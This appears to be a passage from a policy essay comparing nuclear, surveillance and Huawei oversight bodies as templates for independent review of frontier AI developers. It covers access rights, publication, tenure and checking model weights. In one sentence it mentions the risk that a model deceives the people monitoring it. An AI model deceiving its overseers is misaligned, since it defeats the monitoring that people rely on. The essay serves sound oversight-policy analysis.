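| Nuclear safety board | A 1988 law, which Congress strengthened in the 2020 defense act | Whatever the board considers necessary, with few exceptions | Recommendations, inspectors' reports and lists of denials | Congress stepped in after 2018; the 2026 denials continue |
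| Huawei oversight board | An agreement between the government and the company | Huawei's source code and equipment | Annual reports with an overall verdict | Huawei promised repairs; the board said publicly that it doubted them |
| PCLOB | A 2007 law | Classified records of surveillance programs | Detailed reports, with secrets removed | Congress ended one program; a later president fired most of the members |

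### What made the reviews work

A legal right of access helps, but two of these reviews managed without one because the Pentagon wanted money from the committee behind the Drell panel and Huawei wanted to keep selling in Britain. Such leverage can disappear, and a reviewer who depends on a developer's goodwill then has no law to cite if the developer reduces access. The safety board had a legal right of access, so its members could show Congress in 2018 exactly how the department's order departed from the law.

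But the law did not change between July 2025, when the safety board reported no denials, and July 2026, when it reported eight. Somebody with power over the department has to enforce the right. In 2018 the board had enough members to hold public meetings and issue recommendations, and Congress was willing to amend the law. By 2026 the board had only one member, and the secretary didn't reply when that member wrote to him.

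The right to publish without the overseen body's consent matters at least as much. The overseers in these four cases needed permission to publish classified facts, but they could publish their conclusions without it, and this was often enough. A phone company or a minister could act on the finding of "only limited assurance," even though it discloses nothing about how to attack a phone network. METR has a similar right at Anthropic for its risk analysis. The federal research centers that FAS wants would not have this right, since they would send classified reports to their sponsor. Judging by these cases, that is the most serious weakness in the FAS proposal. Officials could fix it by letting a center publish one sentence on whether the NSA's benchmark was sound.

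Secure tenure is the condition American reviewers now most clearly lack. A president who can fire a board's members or leave their seats empty doesn't need to abolish the board or fight it over documents. After *Slaughter*, a new AI safety board in the executive branch would probably have this weakness, whatever term of office Congress set. Congress could put the reviewers under its own control, as it does with the GAO. It could also let the remaining members and staff keep inspecting and reporting when a board has no quorum. The safety board's delegations already allow some of this, and without them Congress might have heard much less about the 2026 denials.

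A temporary panel like Drell's avoids the problem because its members, three outside scientists who report to Congress within a year, don't hold seats that a president can empty. But nobody follows up after the panel reports. Congress could keep that independence and still get follow-up by appointing a panel for each major question about frontier models and asking it to return a year later.

Reviewers also need readers who can act on their conclusions. Drell's panel wrote for a committee that authorized spending, and the Huawei board wrote for ministers and for the phone companies that bought the equipment. PCLOB's phone records report reached a Congress that was already angry about Snowden's disclosures, and it might have achieved much less otherwise. For frontier models, the obvious readers are Congress and the organizations that buy the models. Neither could make much use of a report if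 the rules officials follow when acting on it, like those in the federal framework, were unpublished.

### Where frontier AI differs

Nuclear warheads stay in service for decades, so the Drell panel could spend months on a report that remained relevant for years. METR's October review of Anthropic assessed the risk as of July, and by the time it appeared Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. A one-off panel would struggle to keep up with AI releases. The safety board's resident inspectors, who work at the weapons sites and used to publish weekly reports, are a better example to follow, and the six METR staff with desks at Anthropic come fairly close to that arrangement.

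The Huawei engineers could not confirm that the product they tested matched the one released, but this is easier to check with AI. A developer can compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, and a reviewer with access to the developer's servers can use it to check that the tested and released models match. The fingerprint wouldn't cover the filters, instructions and tools around the model, which a developer can change in an afternoon.

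The American government owns the nuclear weapons plants and runs the surveillance programs, so Congress could give overseers access by passing a law about federal agencies. Frontier models belong to companies, which also employ many of the people who understand them best and can pay them far more than a government board could. Foster, too, had ties to the organizations he oversaw, having run one of the laboratories whose designs he was reviewing. But he had left long before, while an AI reviewer may hope to work for the developer soon.

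A body that checks the NSA's classified benchmark would do much what PCLOB did, because it would review a secret government program and test official claims about it. A body that checks a developer would be closer to the Huawei centre, but Britain could offer Huawei access to its market in return for submitting to review, whereas the American framework is voluntary and explicitly avoids licensing. Officials have shown they can pull a model off the market, but they haven't made outside review a condition of keeping it there.

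People also disagree more about what "safe" means for a model than for a warhead. Warhead designers had to show that if the explosive went off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT was less than one in a million. The Drell panel could ask whether a design met that standard. AI developers and evaluators have no comparable number for the risk that a model will deceive the people monitoring it. METR and Anthropic can agree that a risk is low but disagree about whether Anthropic has shown that it is.

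The Huawei board also worked without such a number. It reported how confident it was that the risks could be managed, and lowered that confidence when the evidence got worse. Cleared AI reviewers could do the same from their first report, before everyone has agreed on a pass or fail threshold, because a finding of "limited assurance" only requires them to be honest about how much they were able to check.
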